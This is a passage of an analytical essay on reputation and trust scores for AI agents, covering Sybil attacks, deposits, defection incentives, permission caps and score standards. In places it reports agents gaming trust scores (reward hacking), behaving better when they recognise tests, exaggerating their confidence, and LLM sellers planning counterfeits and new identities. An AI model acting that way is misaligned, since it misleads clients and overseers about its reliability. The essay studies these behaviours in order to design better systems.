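A less drastic option is to adjust for correlation, using the formula for the effective number of observations. Twenty clones that always agree (ρ = 1) would count as one reviewer. Forty exchange customers whose ratings are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.05) would count as about 14. An operator could estimate ρ from how closely the accounts match in their targets, timing and scores, although a careful attacker would vary all of these.

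Deposits also make faking more expensive. A reviewer locks up money and loses it if a dispute shows that the rating was false. One proposal on Ethereum's forum would require a deposit from anyone reporting a failure and a matching one from an agent that contests the report, and the winner would take both. Another proposal there would require a deposit from each agent that grows with the value of the jobs it can take, so 10,000 fake agents would need 10,000 deposits.

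A deposit works only as well as the process for deciding disputes, as a reply on Ethereum's forum pointed out. If a false rating risks a $5 deposit and the process catches one in ten false ratings, the expected cost is $0.50. An attacker who isn't caught gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money for a while. An honest reviewer who faces a 1% chance of a wrong ruling expects to lose $0.05 and gains nothing from rating, so honest reviewers are likely to stop rating before attackers do.

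Xiong and colleagues want the cost of changing a score to rise with the value that the score controls. This is the right aim, but it is hard to achieve with fees on ratings alone. If ten fake ratings would raise an owner's score enough to bring $500 of extra profit, the fee would have to exceed $50 per rating to make faking unprofitable, and hardly any honest client would pay that to review a $10 job.

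### Learning which raters to believe

A client can also judge raters by their past accuracy. The TRAVOS model of Teacy and colleagues divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example five. When a rater reports a success rate between 0.8 and 1, the client looks at how its own jobs turned out after earlier reports from that rater in the same bin. These outcomes give a beta distribution, and the share of it inside the bin is the rater's accuracy. If 19 of 20 such jobs went well, the accuracy is 0.94. If only 3 of 10 did, it is about 0.0002.

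The model then discounts the report according to its accuracy. It moves the mean and standard deviation of the beta curve implied by the report towards 0.5 and 0.289, the values of the flat curve for an agent with no history. With an accuracy of 0.94, the mean and standard deviation keep 94% of their distance from those values, and with 0.0002 they keep almost none. Finally, the model converts the adjusted mean and standard deviation back into counts of good and bad outcomes.

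A rater the client knows nothing about has its own flat curve, so its accuracy is 0.2, the width of the bin. If such a rater reports 200 good jobs out of 200, the model shrinks the report to about 1.1 good jobs and 0.4 bad ones, so one exaggerating stranger has very little influence.

A crowd of strangers has more influence. If 100 Sybil identities each send that report, their discounted counts add up to about 108 good jobs and 39 bad ones, which give a new agent a score of 0.73. Further accounts can't push the score much higher, but they keep raising the confidence value. A client would then be almost certain that an agent nobody has ever used succeeds 73% of the time. Discounting works best for a client that has long hired on the advice of the same raters. On an open registry, a rater whose accuracy has fallen to 0.0002 can return to 0.2 by opening a new account.

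### What no rating formula can prevent

John Douceur published the basic result on Sybil identities in 2002. RNWY summarises it as showing that such attacks are always possible in a decentralised system without a trusted central authority. If a system can identify participants only by their messages, it can tell them apart only by requiring each one to supply something that one party can't easily multiply, such as the solution to a computing puzzle. Douceur showed that a party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 100 participants. If the system doesn't set all the puzzles at the same moment, the party can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

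Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help for long either. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker with five member accounts can admit as many more as it likes. The deposits proposed for ERC-8004 have a similar weakness, but they depend on money instead of computing power, so a rich attacker can afford many of them.

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a related result for any formula that uses only who rated whom and how highly, and that treats all accounts alike. An attacker can create a fake copy of every account and reproduce every rating among the copies. The copied network has the same structure as the original, so the formula must give each copy the same score as its original. The attacker therefore owns an account that ties with the best agent in the system. At the median fee, reproducing all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about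 $330, plus the cost of opening the accounts and registering the agents.

This proof covers means, medians and caps on each account. It doesn't cover rules that use dates, payments or funding, because a copy made today is younger than the original and its money has to come from somewhere. Those rules can only catch attackers who haven't faked that information too.

Cheng and Friedman also found scores that resist copying. These scores measure trust from one participant's point of view. Suppose a client puts 5 units of trust in an agent, and that agent puts 2 units in the attacker's account. An account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the client, like water through pipes of those sizes, so the attacker's score is 2. The attacker's fake accounts can rate one another as highly as they like, but the client's trust can reach them only through the attacker's account, so none of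 them can score above 2. However, a thousand of them could each score 2, which would still fool a client who counted trusted raters.

Like Anduin's separate ratings for each buyer, this method gives little help to a buyer with no history. A marketplace can give that buyer a starting point by accepting ratings only from parties whose legal identity it has checked. Each fake rater then costs about as much as setting up a shell company, but clients have to trust the marketplace to do the checking.

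## Good behaviour as a strategy

A marketplace's trust scores could be misleading even if every rating came from a different client who paid for a real job and reported on it honestly, because the agent's owner still chooses which jobs the agent takes and when it behaves well.

Kerr and Cohen's *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009) tested this on trust models for software agents, including the beta formula and TRAVOS. Researchers had often tested such models against sellers that cheated at random. Kerr and Cohen added sellers that planned their cheating and used only ordinary sales, some honest and some not. These sellers succeeded without knowing which trust model the buyers used, so keeping a formula secret gives little protection.

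### Easy jobs and one large one

The mildest tactic is to accept only easy jobs. Suppose travel agents D and E both get 99% of rail tickets right, but D gets only 60% of multi-city flights right and E gets 80%. If D accepts only rail jobs and E accepts equal numbers of both, D's success rate is 99% and E's is 89.5%. D ranks higher although it is no better than E at either kind of job. D's owner may not intend to mislead anyone, since it is sensible to decline jobs the agent would probably fail.

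An owner can also produce easy successes without any clients. On kavachOS's points ledger, 2,500 harmless lookups in an afternoon raise an agent's score from 50 to 75, within the "trusted" level, and all the calls are real and permitted.

Comparing each result with the usual result for that kind of job corrects for easy work. If a typical agent succeeds at 98% of rail jobs and 60% of flights, D is 1 point above the rate expected for its jobs, and E is 10.5 points above. The marketplace needs enough results for each kind of job, and somebody has to classify the jobs honestly. An owner who could classify their own agent's jobs would describe easy ones as hard. Tomašev and colleagues list properties that a client could record with each job, including its complexity, how serious a failure would be, whether the result is reversible and how easy it is to check.

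The more profitable tactic, which Kerr and Cohen call value imbalance, is to be honest in small sales and cheat in a large one. Say an agent does 200 jobs at $5 each, with the 25% margin used in their simulation. It makes a $250 profit while building a beta score of 0.995. A client then gives it a $5,000 job, and the agent keeps the money without doing the work.

Weighting each job by its price doesn't prevent this. Before the theft, the record holds $1,000 of good work and no bad work, so a beta score computed in dollars is 0.999 when the victim checks it. The score falls to 0.17 only after the theft adds $5,000 of bad work. A record split by job value would have shown the victim that the agent had never handled a job worth more than $5.

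### Cheating and rebuilding

An agent can cheat repeatedly if it rebuilds trust each time. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, modelled a con-man that behaves well a fixed number of times, cheats once and repeats the cycle. They tested this strategy on an early trust model by Yu and Singh, in which trust starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. Each good deal closed 5% of the gap to 1, and the penalty setting for a bad deal was ten times as large.

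If the con-man cheats after every 20 good deals, its trust reaches 0.64 before the first bad deal and falls to 0.28 after it. It then reaches 0.74 before the second and 0.82 before the third. In simulations of 400 interactions, con-men that made more than ten good deals before cheating ended up rated trustworthy. Salehi-Abari and White compare this to an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a rating above 90%.

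The proposed remedy makes each bad deal lower trust more than the last and makes trust recover more slowly. The first bad deal halves the amount that the next good one adds. But the rule doesn't distinguish a con-man from an honest agent that sometimes fails. A con-man that cheats once in 41 deals succeeds 97.6% of the time, slightly more often than agent B. The penalty setting also never decreases. It starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after about seven failures if trust is around 0.6 each time, so B's six honest failures would have taken it most of the way. At 0.9, one more failure would cut a trust value of 0.8 to −0.5.

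Delays in discovering fraud also help a cheater. In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, so a seller with 20 orders a day could cheat on 280 orders before the first complaint. For a travel agent, the delay could be months, because a client may discover a false booking only at the airport.

An owner who plans to leave the market will have no more use for a good score, and so can cheat as much as possible before leaving. Kerr and Cohen found this problem in most trust models. It also happens among people. A study of eBay sellers found that negative feedback rose by 44% before the sellers left.

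### Starting again under a new name

An agent can drop a bad record by starting again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. This limits how much a low score can deter bad behaviour. A new agent scores 0.5 under the beta formula, so a severity weight that cuts a score to 0.1 deters barely more than one that cuts it to 0.5, unless getting a new identity takes money or effort.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick worked out how much everyone else loses from this. In their game, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Each player can see the history attached to the other's name, and in every round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

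If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, one can cheat, return as a newcomer and cheat again, earning 2 a round instead of 1. Treating newcomers badly at first prevents this, and Friedman and Resnick call it making them "pay their dues". A player who cheats then gains 1 in that round but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next, a loss of 2. They proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, or if a few are malicious, no other arrangement can produce much more cooperation in a large population.

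This supports the low starting scores that some designers use to deter agents from changing identity, even in a marketplace where most newcomers are honest. The harm to honest newcomers depends on how many there are. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, found that penalising all newcomers does serious harm only when users come and go quickly. Agent registries, where one account can register any number of agents, probably have high turnover.

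### When defection pays

*Tempting the Agent* models these tactics as a single choice. In each period the agent either works honestly or defects, which means it takes what it can from its current clients and starts again in a worse position.

In the model, a reputation has a level, F, and a maturity, M, both between 0 and 1. The level is how good the ratings are, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports them, so they correspond roughly to the trust score and the confidence value. Together they determine v, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in a period. In the paper's numerical examples, v is √(F × M). An agent with a level of 0.95 and a maturity of 0.04 has a v of 0.19, and one with the same level and a maturity of 0.9 has a v of 0.92, nearly five times as much business.

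An honest agent earns a fee on v. A defecting agent takes a larger share of v, but may forfeit a deposit and has to pay to get started again. Looking at one period only, defection pays if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)] · v − κR > 0

- θ is the share of the entrusted value that the agent can take.
- f is the fee that an honest agent earns, as a share of the same value.
- κS is the stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it defects, again as a share of v.
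- a is the cost of keeping money locked up in the stake for one period, per dollar staked.
- κR is the fixed cost of returning to business after defecting, such as registering and promoting a new identity.

The term κS(1 − a) is slightly smaller than κS because the honest agent also loses the use of the money it stakes.

Suppose the agent can take half of the value (θ = 0.5), the fee is 5% (f = 0.05), starting again costs $10 (κR = 10) and there is no stake. The condition becomes 0.45v > 10, so defecting immediately is profitable when v is above about $22. The true threshold is a little lower because the condition leaves out the money a defecting agent saves by not doing the work well.

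Since v grows with maturity, an agent with a high score and a short record may handle too little business for defection to be worthwhile. Its incentive to defect grows as its record gets longer. A minimum observation count therefore protects clients from newcomers whose high scores are due to luck, but an agent that plans to cheat will wait until it has passed the minimum.

### Once future income counts

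An honest agent also keeps its future fees. The model values them using a discount factor, β, the value today of a dollar earned next period. At a β of 0.8, earning $1 every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.8), or $5. The factor is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, and close to 0 for an owner who is about to leave.

The paper gives an exact answer for the case where one period's work hardly changes the agent's reputation. The table applies it to the example above, assuming that a new identity attracts almost no business. The last column adds a 20% stake that costs the agent 2% of its value each period.

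| Discount factor | Value of $1 every period | Defection pays above, no stake | Defection pays above, 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (this period only) | $1.00 | $22 | $39 |
| 0.8 | $5.00 | $40 | $143 |
| 0.85 | $6.67 | $60 | never |
| 0.9 | $10.00 | never | never |

Without a stake, the effect of a better reputation depends on whether θ is larger than f/(1 − β), the value of all future fees on a dollar of business. At a β of 0.8, the fees are worth 25 cents per dollar and the agent can steal 50 cents, so a better reputation increases the temptation. At a β of 0.95, the fees are worth a full dollar, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. The common intuitions that reputation keeps people honest and that it is an asset to cash in can therefore both be right, for different agents.

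Cheap new identities can make stealing more profitable than honest work for small agents. Suppose β is 0.95, starting again is free and a new identity immediately attracts $1 of business per period. An owner who steals and restarts every period collects 50 cents each time, which is more than an agent handling less than $19 per period earns from honest work. The calculation overstates the problem because it leaves out honest agents' growth, but it shows why free registration attracts small-scale cheats even where large agents have good reasons to behave.

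The paper shows that, other things equal, cheating is more attractive when an agent keeps part of its established reputation than when it has to start over. Under the beta formula, a theft that counts as one bad job barely lowers a score built on 1,000 good ones, so the owner doesn't need a new identity.

### What a stake costs

In the example, removing the one-period temptation at any volume requires a stake of 0.45/0.98, or 46% of the entrusted value. If β is 0.8, future fees reduce the required stake to 28%. Both stakes are large for an agent whose fee is 5%.

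Stakes also reduce the effort of agents that stay honest. These agents forfeit nothing, but they pay the cost of locked-up money in every period, which makes extra business less profitable. The paper therefore advises making the stake no larger than is needed to prevent defection. It also finds that effort rises as a reputation matures but falls as its level rises, because an agent with excellent ratings gains little from another one.

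If locked-up money is expensive and the agent is patient (a greater than 1 − β), a larger stake can even make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to defect. Within the model's limits, this never makes an otherwise honest agent defect. The paper leaves open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee brings in.

The paper doesn't test this theory on data from real agents. The model has no random failures, so clients never mistake bad luck for cheating or the reverse. The exact solution becomes less accurate when reputations change quickly, as they do with a fast forgetting factor.

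### Agents that learn what the score rewards

All of these tactics can arise without a dishonest owner. If a developer trains an agent on its trust score, or keeps whichever version scores highest, the agent will come to do whatever raises the score. Tomašev and colleagues describe the general problem, known as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

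An agent could learn to raise its AgentLair score by doing things its task doesn't require. The score combines measures of consistency, restraint and transparency (Pico, 2026, *From 0 to 41*). A steady error rate counts as consistent even if it is high. One part of the restraint measure is highest when the agent uses 60% of the kinds of action available to it, so an agent that needs only a third of them would gain by using others it doesn't need. An active agent that never asks for human help loses points, so it would gain by asking unnecessary questions.

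AgentLair also cuts the score by 15% if all three measures are above 0.95, on the theory that real agents vary and a perfect one is probably faking. An agent with a long record and 0.96 on all three measures scores about 82 out of 100. If it let its transparency fall to 0.80, it would avoid the penalty and, by the published weights, score about 93, so an agent trained on this score would learn to be less transparent.

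Agents can report their own activity on other services to AgentLair, and Pico writes that such reports can raise a score but never lower it. AgentLair gives these reports less weight than events it observes itself and limits how many observations count per day. Both measures slow the growth of a confidence value, but an agent that reports only its successes still benefits.

Language models also find such opportunities without training on a score. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had GPT-4o agents buy and sell products in a simulated market with public ratings. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Nobody instructed them to cheat. When questioned before acting, every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when ratings would no longer matter.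 About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 23% to exploit the difference between small and large sales.

Asking a model about a loophole may suggest it, so these figures probably overstate what the sellers would have thought of unprompted. Their behaviour was milder, with about 13% of sales counterfeit, although cheating always paid more in the short run.

### Behaving well in tests

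Some systems compute scores partly from tests, such as the requests that Red Hat's tool generates. A test score predicts an agent's behaviour at work only if the agent behaves the same way there as in the test. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced models in controlled settings recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour in response. AI developers have reported similar findings in general terms.

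Recognising only some tests is enough to distort an agent's score. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real jobs, recognises 80% of tests and never breaks the rule when it recognises one. Its failure rate in tests will be 20% of 5%, or 1%, and running more tests will not correct the error.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. If its training rewarded careful behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests, it may have learned to be careful in those situations.

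### Strategic reports of confidence

Many agents state how confident they are before they act, and Sato's draft gives the accuracy of those statements more weight than any other part of the composite score. An agent that earns a fee whenever a client hires it has a reason to state high confidence.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model this over two periods. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The client then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself, which costs more but always succeeds. The agent gets its fee even if it fails. The client doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how well it does only if she hires it.

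Honest reporting can't last in this game. A client who believed that every agent reported honestly would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. When a client hires only after confident reports, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure always claims high confidence. If a single failure would ruin its reputation, the agent exaggerates only some of the time, provided that it cares enough about the next fee.

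The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the client would hire it and how well its reputation would survive a failure. A model that understood its clients better might therefore exaggerate more.

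The pattern held when the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice maths questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%, a gap of about 10 points. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 19 points. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

The researchers calculated that the exaggeration in the first experiment eliminated 68% of what a trusting client would have gained from an honest agent. Even if the client knew exactly how the agent misreported, 71% of that loss would remain. If an agent claims high confidence on most of the tasks it will fail, a sceptical client can discount the claim but can't tell which tasks those are.

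A trust score could count exaggeration against the agent, but the penalty would have to grow with the fee. A fixed penalty would discourage exaggeration on small jobs and have little effect on large ones. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success and claims 90%. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the claim and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure), which here averages 0.57. If the fee is $10, each point of penalty must cost the agent more than about $17.50 to make the claim unprofitable. If the fee is $1,000, each point must cost more than about $1,750.

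An agent can also hide a weakness by reporting low confidence, since the client then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. In the game, this helps the agent only if the client thinks fewer than half of agents are honest, and the language model almost never did it.

### Unannounced checks

A client can check some jobs at random without telling the agent which ones. If a check catches cheating before the agent gets the money, an agent that cheats gains G on an unchecked job and loses L on a checked one. Cheating loses money on average once the probability of a check exceeds G/(G + L). A client who checks one job in four can deter a $500 theft if getting caught costs the agent more than $1,500. If the agent can return under a free new identity, L is close to zero and the client would have to check nearly every job.

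The checks must also cover the jobs on which the agent might cheat. An agent that defects only when v exceeds $22 will pass any number of $5 checks. Testing it at $5,000 requires giving it real control of $5,000, or a simulation it can't tell from a real job.

Clients tend to do the opposite and check trusted agents less, as the language models in *Trust Between AI Agents* did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a penalty to compensate for this in a marketplace that sees only buyers' complaints:

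penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, D is the complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ keeps honest sellers from losing reputation over the complaints that everyone gets. The factor λ makes complaints count more against highly rated sellers, because their buyers are less likely to notice or report a false claim. With the researchers' value of 3.6 for λ, the penalty for a complaint above the allowance is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation.

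That value assumes that misled customers of the top-rated seller complain only about 22% as often. The marketplace can't observe this rate, and Yang and colleagues treat it as an assumption that future audits could test. If highly rated sellers' customers complain just as readily, the rule would punish good sellers too harshly for occasional failures.

### Deposits and accountable owners

Lei and colleagues tested deposits by letting sellers attach a guarantee to a product. The seller put up $8 for a high-quality listing, and a buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to claim the money. On average over five runs, counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, although total sales rose. Buyers and sellers both earned more.

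A false guarantee earned the seller $6 if nobody claimed and lost $2 if somebody did, so it paid less than an honest high-quality sale if buyers claimed more than a quarter of the time. Claims were easy because buyers learned the true quality after every purchase and the system settled every claim correctly. A client who suspects that a travel agent booked a worse fare than it could have found would have a much harder time proving it. The protection also weakened when the researchers told sellers to expect a price war. Counterfeits then averaged 8.0 with guarantees and 9.8 without, too small a difference to mean much over five runs.

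A deposit can also be reputation instead of money. In a system that Kerr and Cohen proposed earlier, sellers earn units of trust through honest sales and must set aside some of them for each new sale, in proportion to its value. A seller that has made only $5 sales wouldn't have enough units for a $5,000 one. But a seller with steady business builds up spare units and can cheat with those without losing any it needs. Newcomers also need some units to begin with, so anyone can get more by starting again under a new name.

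Tying every agent to an accountable owner makes it expensive to start again under a new identity. In the earlier example, if an owner who was caught lost $5,000 of other business instead of paying $10 for a new identity, one-period defection would be profitable only above about $11,000. Friedman and Resnick propose a version that protects privacy, in which a trusted issuer gives each person one identifier per market, unconnected to their real name. The person can't get a second one, so a bad record stays with them. This would work for agents if each owner had one identifier and all their agents shared its record, but one faulty agent among many would then hurt an honest owner.

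Deposits and shared records put pressure on an agent's owner, but that pressure doesn't automatically change what the language model does. Yang and colleagues found that models writing product listings under competitive pressure made false claims in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The models made far fewer false claims when these cost them sales and a short automated note after each drop in their rating asked them to reconsider what might have caused it. Merely stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction in their reasoning. An owner with a deposit at risk still has to test whether the agent behaves differently because of it.

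## Using a score to decide what an agent may do

A client who has a trust score still has to decide whether to give the agent a particular job. Suppose a success is worth G to the client and a failure costs L, both compared with what the client would otherwise do, such as booking the trip by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the job is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if

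p > L / (L + G)

If a success saves $10 and a failure means a $20 rebooking fee, the threshold is 20/30, or 0.67. Agents A and B both clear it, with beta scores of 0.857 and 0.965. If a failure costs $990, the threshold is 990/1000, or 0.99, and both agents fall short. The top of B's 95% interval is 0.986, so B almost certainly fails too often for this job, and more observations are unlikely to change that.

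The client could still use B and pay somebody to check each result before it takes effect. Without checks, B's failures on the $990 job would cost about $34 per job on average. With a $5 check that catches every failure, the client would instead make an average profit of $4.65. If the check misses one failure in ten, the profit falls to about $1.20, and if it misses one in five, the client loses money. For expensive jobs, how well the results are checked can therefore matter as much as the agent's score.

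### When to use the lower bound

For a single job, the client needs only the best estimate of p to apply the rule. The uncertainty around that estimate doesn't matter if the prior is right and the client can afford the loss. But the estimate may be too high. The average profit equals (L + G) × (p − threshold), so each percentage point by which a score overstates p makes the average profit per job a hundredth of L + G lower than expected. That is 30 cents on the job with the $20 fee and $10 on the $990 job, where $10 is the entire gain from a success.

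Scores from short records can be wrong by more than 0.01. A's score ranged from 0.40 to 0.92 depending only on the choice of prior, and a client who hires the highest scorer among many new agents will often get one whose score is high by luck. Using the Wilson lower bound instead of the beta score is a crude way to allow for such errors. At a threshold of 0.99, an agent with a clean record qualifies after 99 jobs with the beta score and after 381 with the lower bound.

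On cheap jobs, this caution loses more money than it saves. A's lower bound of 0.566 would exclude it from the job with the $20 fee, even though its beta score implies an average profit of $5.71. A client could reasonably use the score when the potential loss is small and the lower bound when it is large.

A third category is useful for agents that are neither clearly trusted nor clearly untrusted. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes robots that share out service requests and keep a beta score for one another's conduct. The system classifies a robot only when there is enough evidence and enough confidence in the result, and otherwise labels the robot "suspect". A client could give suspect agents work but check all of it.

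### Caps that grow with the record

In many jobs the possible loss is the amount of money the agent handles, while the gain, such as an hour of staff time, stays about the same. The client can then solve the rule for the largest loss worth risking:

cap = G × p / (1 − p)

With the beta score, p / (1 − p) is (r + 1) / (s + 1), where r and s are the numbers of good and bad outcomes. With the Wilson lower bound and a clean record of n jobs, it is n / 3.84, so if G is $10, each clean job raises the cap by $2.60. The table gives the caps for several records.

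| Good, bad | Cap from beta score | Cap from lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $10 | $0 |
| 5, 0 (agent A) | $60 | $13 |
| 5, 1 (A after a failure) | $30 | $8 |
| 194, 6 (agent B) | $279 | $146 |
| 200, 0 | $2,010 | $521 |
| 200, 1 | $1,005 | $352 |

A marketplace has to set newcomers' cap above zero so that they can start, as AbbaBaba does with its $10 limit.

Caps also limit how much an agent can steal. The agent that did 200 honest $5 jobs before stealing $5,000 could have taken only $521 under the lower-bound cap. Even that is too high, because success at $5 jobs is weak evidence of behaviour at $500. If only jobs worth at least a fifth of the new amount counted as evidence, this agent could not go above $25 until it had done some larger jobs. The cap should also apply to the total value of an agent's unfinished jobs. Otherwise the agent could accept ten $521 jobs at once and cheat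 on all of them. A single client can't see the agent's other open jobs, so a marketplace would have to enforce this.

The same formula shows that choosing the best agent and deciding whether to hire it are separate questions. In Chishti and colleagues' example, the agent with 30 expert-checked audits, which has an 85% success rate, is a better choice for the $10 million contract than the agent with 500 debugging jobs. If a failed audit lost the whole $10 million, a successful one would have to be worth about $1.8 million before hiring that agent without further checks made sense.

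### Raising an agent's authority

Organisations that run agents usually set permissions in levels instead of dollar amounts. Sato gives each agent a ceiling from 1 to 3. The system recommends raising it by one level if all five of the agent's scores reach the operator's thresholds, each score rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has happened in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the increase, and operators can't turn off this requirement.

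Requiring every score to pass prevents a good average from hiding one bad score, but it also delays good agents by chance. Sato computes each trend over the last 10 sessions but doesn't specify how large a dip counts as a decline. If a steady agent had a 20% chance of an apparent dip in each score, and the dips were independent, all five trends would be free of apparent dips only about a third of the time.

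Sato's own worked example seems to break the rule about 20 sessions. It raises a booking agent's ceiling from 2 to 3, the maximum, after 30 sessions, and treats every score as having enough evidence. But the judgement score depends on requests for human help, and the agent has made no more than four. The agent reached its goal in 26 of the 30 sessions, a success rate of 0.87 with a lower bound of 0.70. At a rate of 0.70, unchecked work is worthwhile only if the harm from a failure is less than about 2.4 times the benefit of a success. A person reviewing the recommendation would see the score of 0.87 and the number of sessions, but would have to work out the lower bound.

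If an operator's policy refers to scores directly, a score can also widen what an agent does without anyone approving the change. In one of Sato's examples, an agent may read health data in a booking record once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgement score 0.70, provided that neither the composite score nor its parts carry a low-confidence flag. The agent's credential must already permit such access, but the score determines when it begins, so an error in the score can give the agent access without human review. An operator who wants a person to decide about health data should leave it out of such policies.

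### Cutting it quickly

Sato's system recommends lowering an agent's ceiling by one level if any score falls below a threshold, if a strongly negative event occurs, or if inactivity has lowered the composite too far. The detailed rules let operators automate only the reductions with the lowest urgency. A strongly negative event, such as a session that ended in a policy violation, has the highest urgency and always waits for a person. An operator who automated reductions under these rules would automatically restrict an agent whose score had slipped a little, but an agent that had just broken a policy could start another session with its old authority until somebody answered the alert. The draft's introduction allows automatic cuts after strongly negative events, while its section on decay requires approval for every cut, so implementers will have to choose which rule to follow.

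Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, argues that an agent should lose autonomy immediately and regain it slowly, because missing a dangerous failure usually does much more harm than supervising a safe agent for a while. After one failed check, the agent needs one more level of supervision for that kind of action, and it returns to the lower level only after a sustained run of passes. This argument agrees with the decision rule, in which the loss is up to L for wrongly trusting an agent and at most G for wrongly restricting it.

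Another reason for the asymmetry is that an owner who inflates an agent's score gains nothing from automatic reductions, but automatic increases would give the agent more authority. Requiring a person to approve increases makes this harder, though perhaps not by much, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

The main drawback is that the rule can hold back agents that are good but imperfect. Suppose an agent loses a level at each failure and regains one after 20 passes in a row. An agent that passes 97% of its checks, like B, needs about 28 checks on average to do that, and it fails about once in 33, so it would lose levels almost as often as it gained them. An agent that passes 99% would need about 22 checks and fail once in 100. One that passes 80% would need more than 400 and would practically never recover. The rule separates good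 agents from mediocre ones, but whether it gives B enough freedom depends on how long a run it requires. Zagarella acknowledges that too long a wait makes recovery from a false failure disproportionately slow, and advises setting it according to how serious an error would be.

Immediate cuts can also do damage. Sato points out that a half-finished network change can be worse than a finished one or none at all, and under the draft a reduction also revokes permissions that the agent has passed on to other agents. Automatic cuts would be safer if they blocked new jobs at once and left a person to decide about the ones in progress. Where outsiders can submit ratings, automatic cuts also give competitors an easy way to disable an agent.

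Tomašev and colleagues would go further than Sato in both directions. Under what they call graduated authority, agents with little trust work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system immediately cancels its access and any access it has given to others.

The framework's permission rules limit what a good score allows an agent to do. For routine, reversible work, an agent whose reputation is above a threshold can get standing permission. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent gets access only for the duration of a task, with human approval where appropriate. This is sensible, because no realistic record is long enough to justify unsupervised work where a failure does thousands of times more harm than a success does good. The framework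 gives no formulas or thresholds, so it doesn't define where routine work ends.

### Whether two scores of 0.8 mean the same

All these rules depend on the relying party knowing what the number means. Hood standardises how a provider publishes a score but leaves the calculation to the provider as its intellectual property. The AGTP draft invites credit bureaus such as Experian to become providers.

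The provider must sign the score together with the date and time it was calculated. Before using the score to decide what an agent may do, a relying party must verify the signature and check that the score is between 0 and 1, is recent enough, and comes from a provider the party recognises. These checks stop an agent from editing its score or presenting an old one.

Hood recommends accepting scores up to 24 hours old for read-only requests, 5 minutes old for actions with outside effects and 30 seconds old for payments. But providers only have to refresh scores every five minutes for agents that make payments. At that rate, a score would be fresh enough for a payment only a tenth of the time. The timestamp also shows when the provider calculated the score, not when the agent did the work, so a score calculated ten seconds ago could be based entirely on jobs from last year.

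In the draft, a score of 0 means no trust, 0.5 means too little evidence for a higher score, and 1 means complete positive evidence. Each relying party decides how to treat the values in between. A score of 0.8 therefore need not mean that the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the decision rule can't use the score until someone establishes the corresponding success rate. The draft also has no standard field for the number of observations, so a relying party can't compute a lower bound.

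Under the formulas from earlier sections, very different records can produce the same score. Each record below scores about 0.8, or 80 out of 100.

| Method | A record that scores about 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Beta formula, uniform prior | 3 good jobs out of 3 |
| Wilson lower bound | 88 good jobs out of 100 |
| Quicknode, with validation registry | one rating of 90, no validations |
| kavachOS | 2,500 permitted calls, 1 denied call, a 10-point age bonus |

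Hood compares trust score providers to credit bureaus, which can also disagree. The comparison helps only if relying parties can find out how each provider's scores have related to results. Otherwise, an owner who can choose a provider has an incentive to pick the most generous one. Hood does recommend that providers publish their methods and rely more on observed behaviour than on compliance with their own policies.

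Other specifications include how to calculate the score. Sharif (2026) has sections on weighting the dimensions and computing the score, and Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) defines a score model and tiers that all its software kits must follow. This makes scores within one system easier to compare, but an ATTP score still isn't comparable with a Microsoft one. Even two providers with the same formula can score the same agent differently if one counts client ratings and the other counts permitted tool calls.

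### Whether scores predict later behaviour

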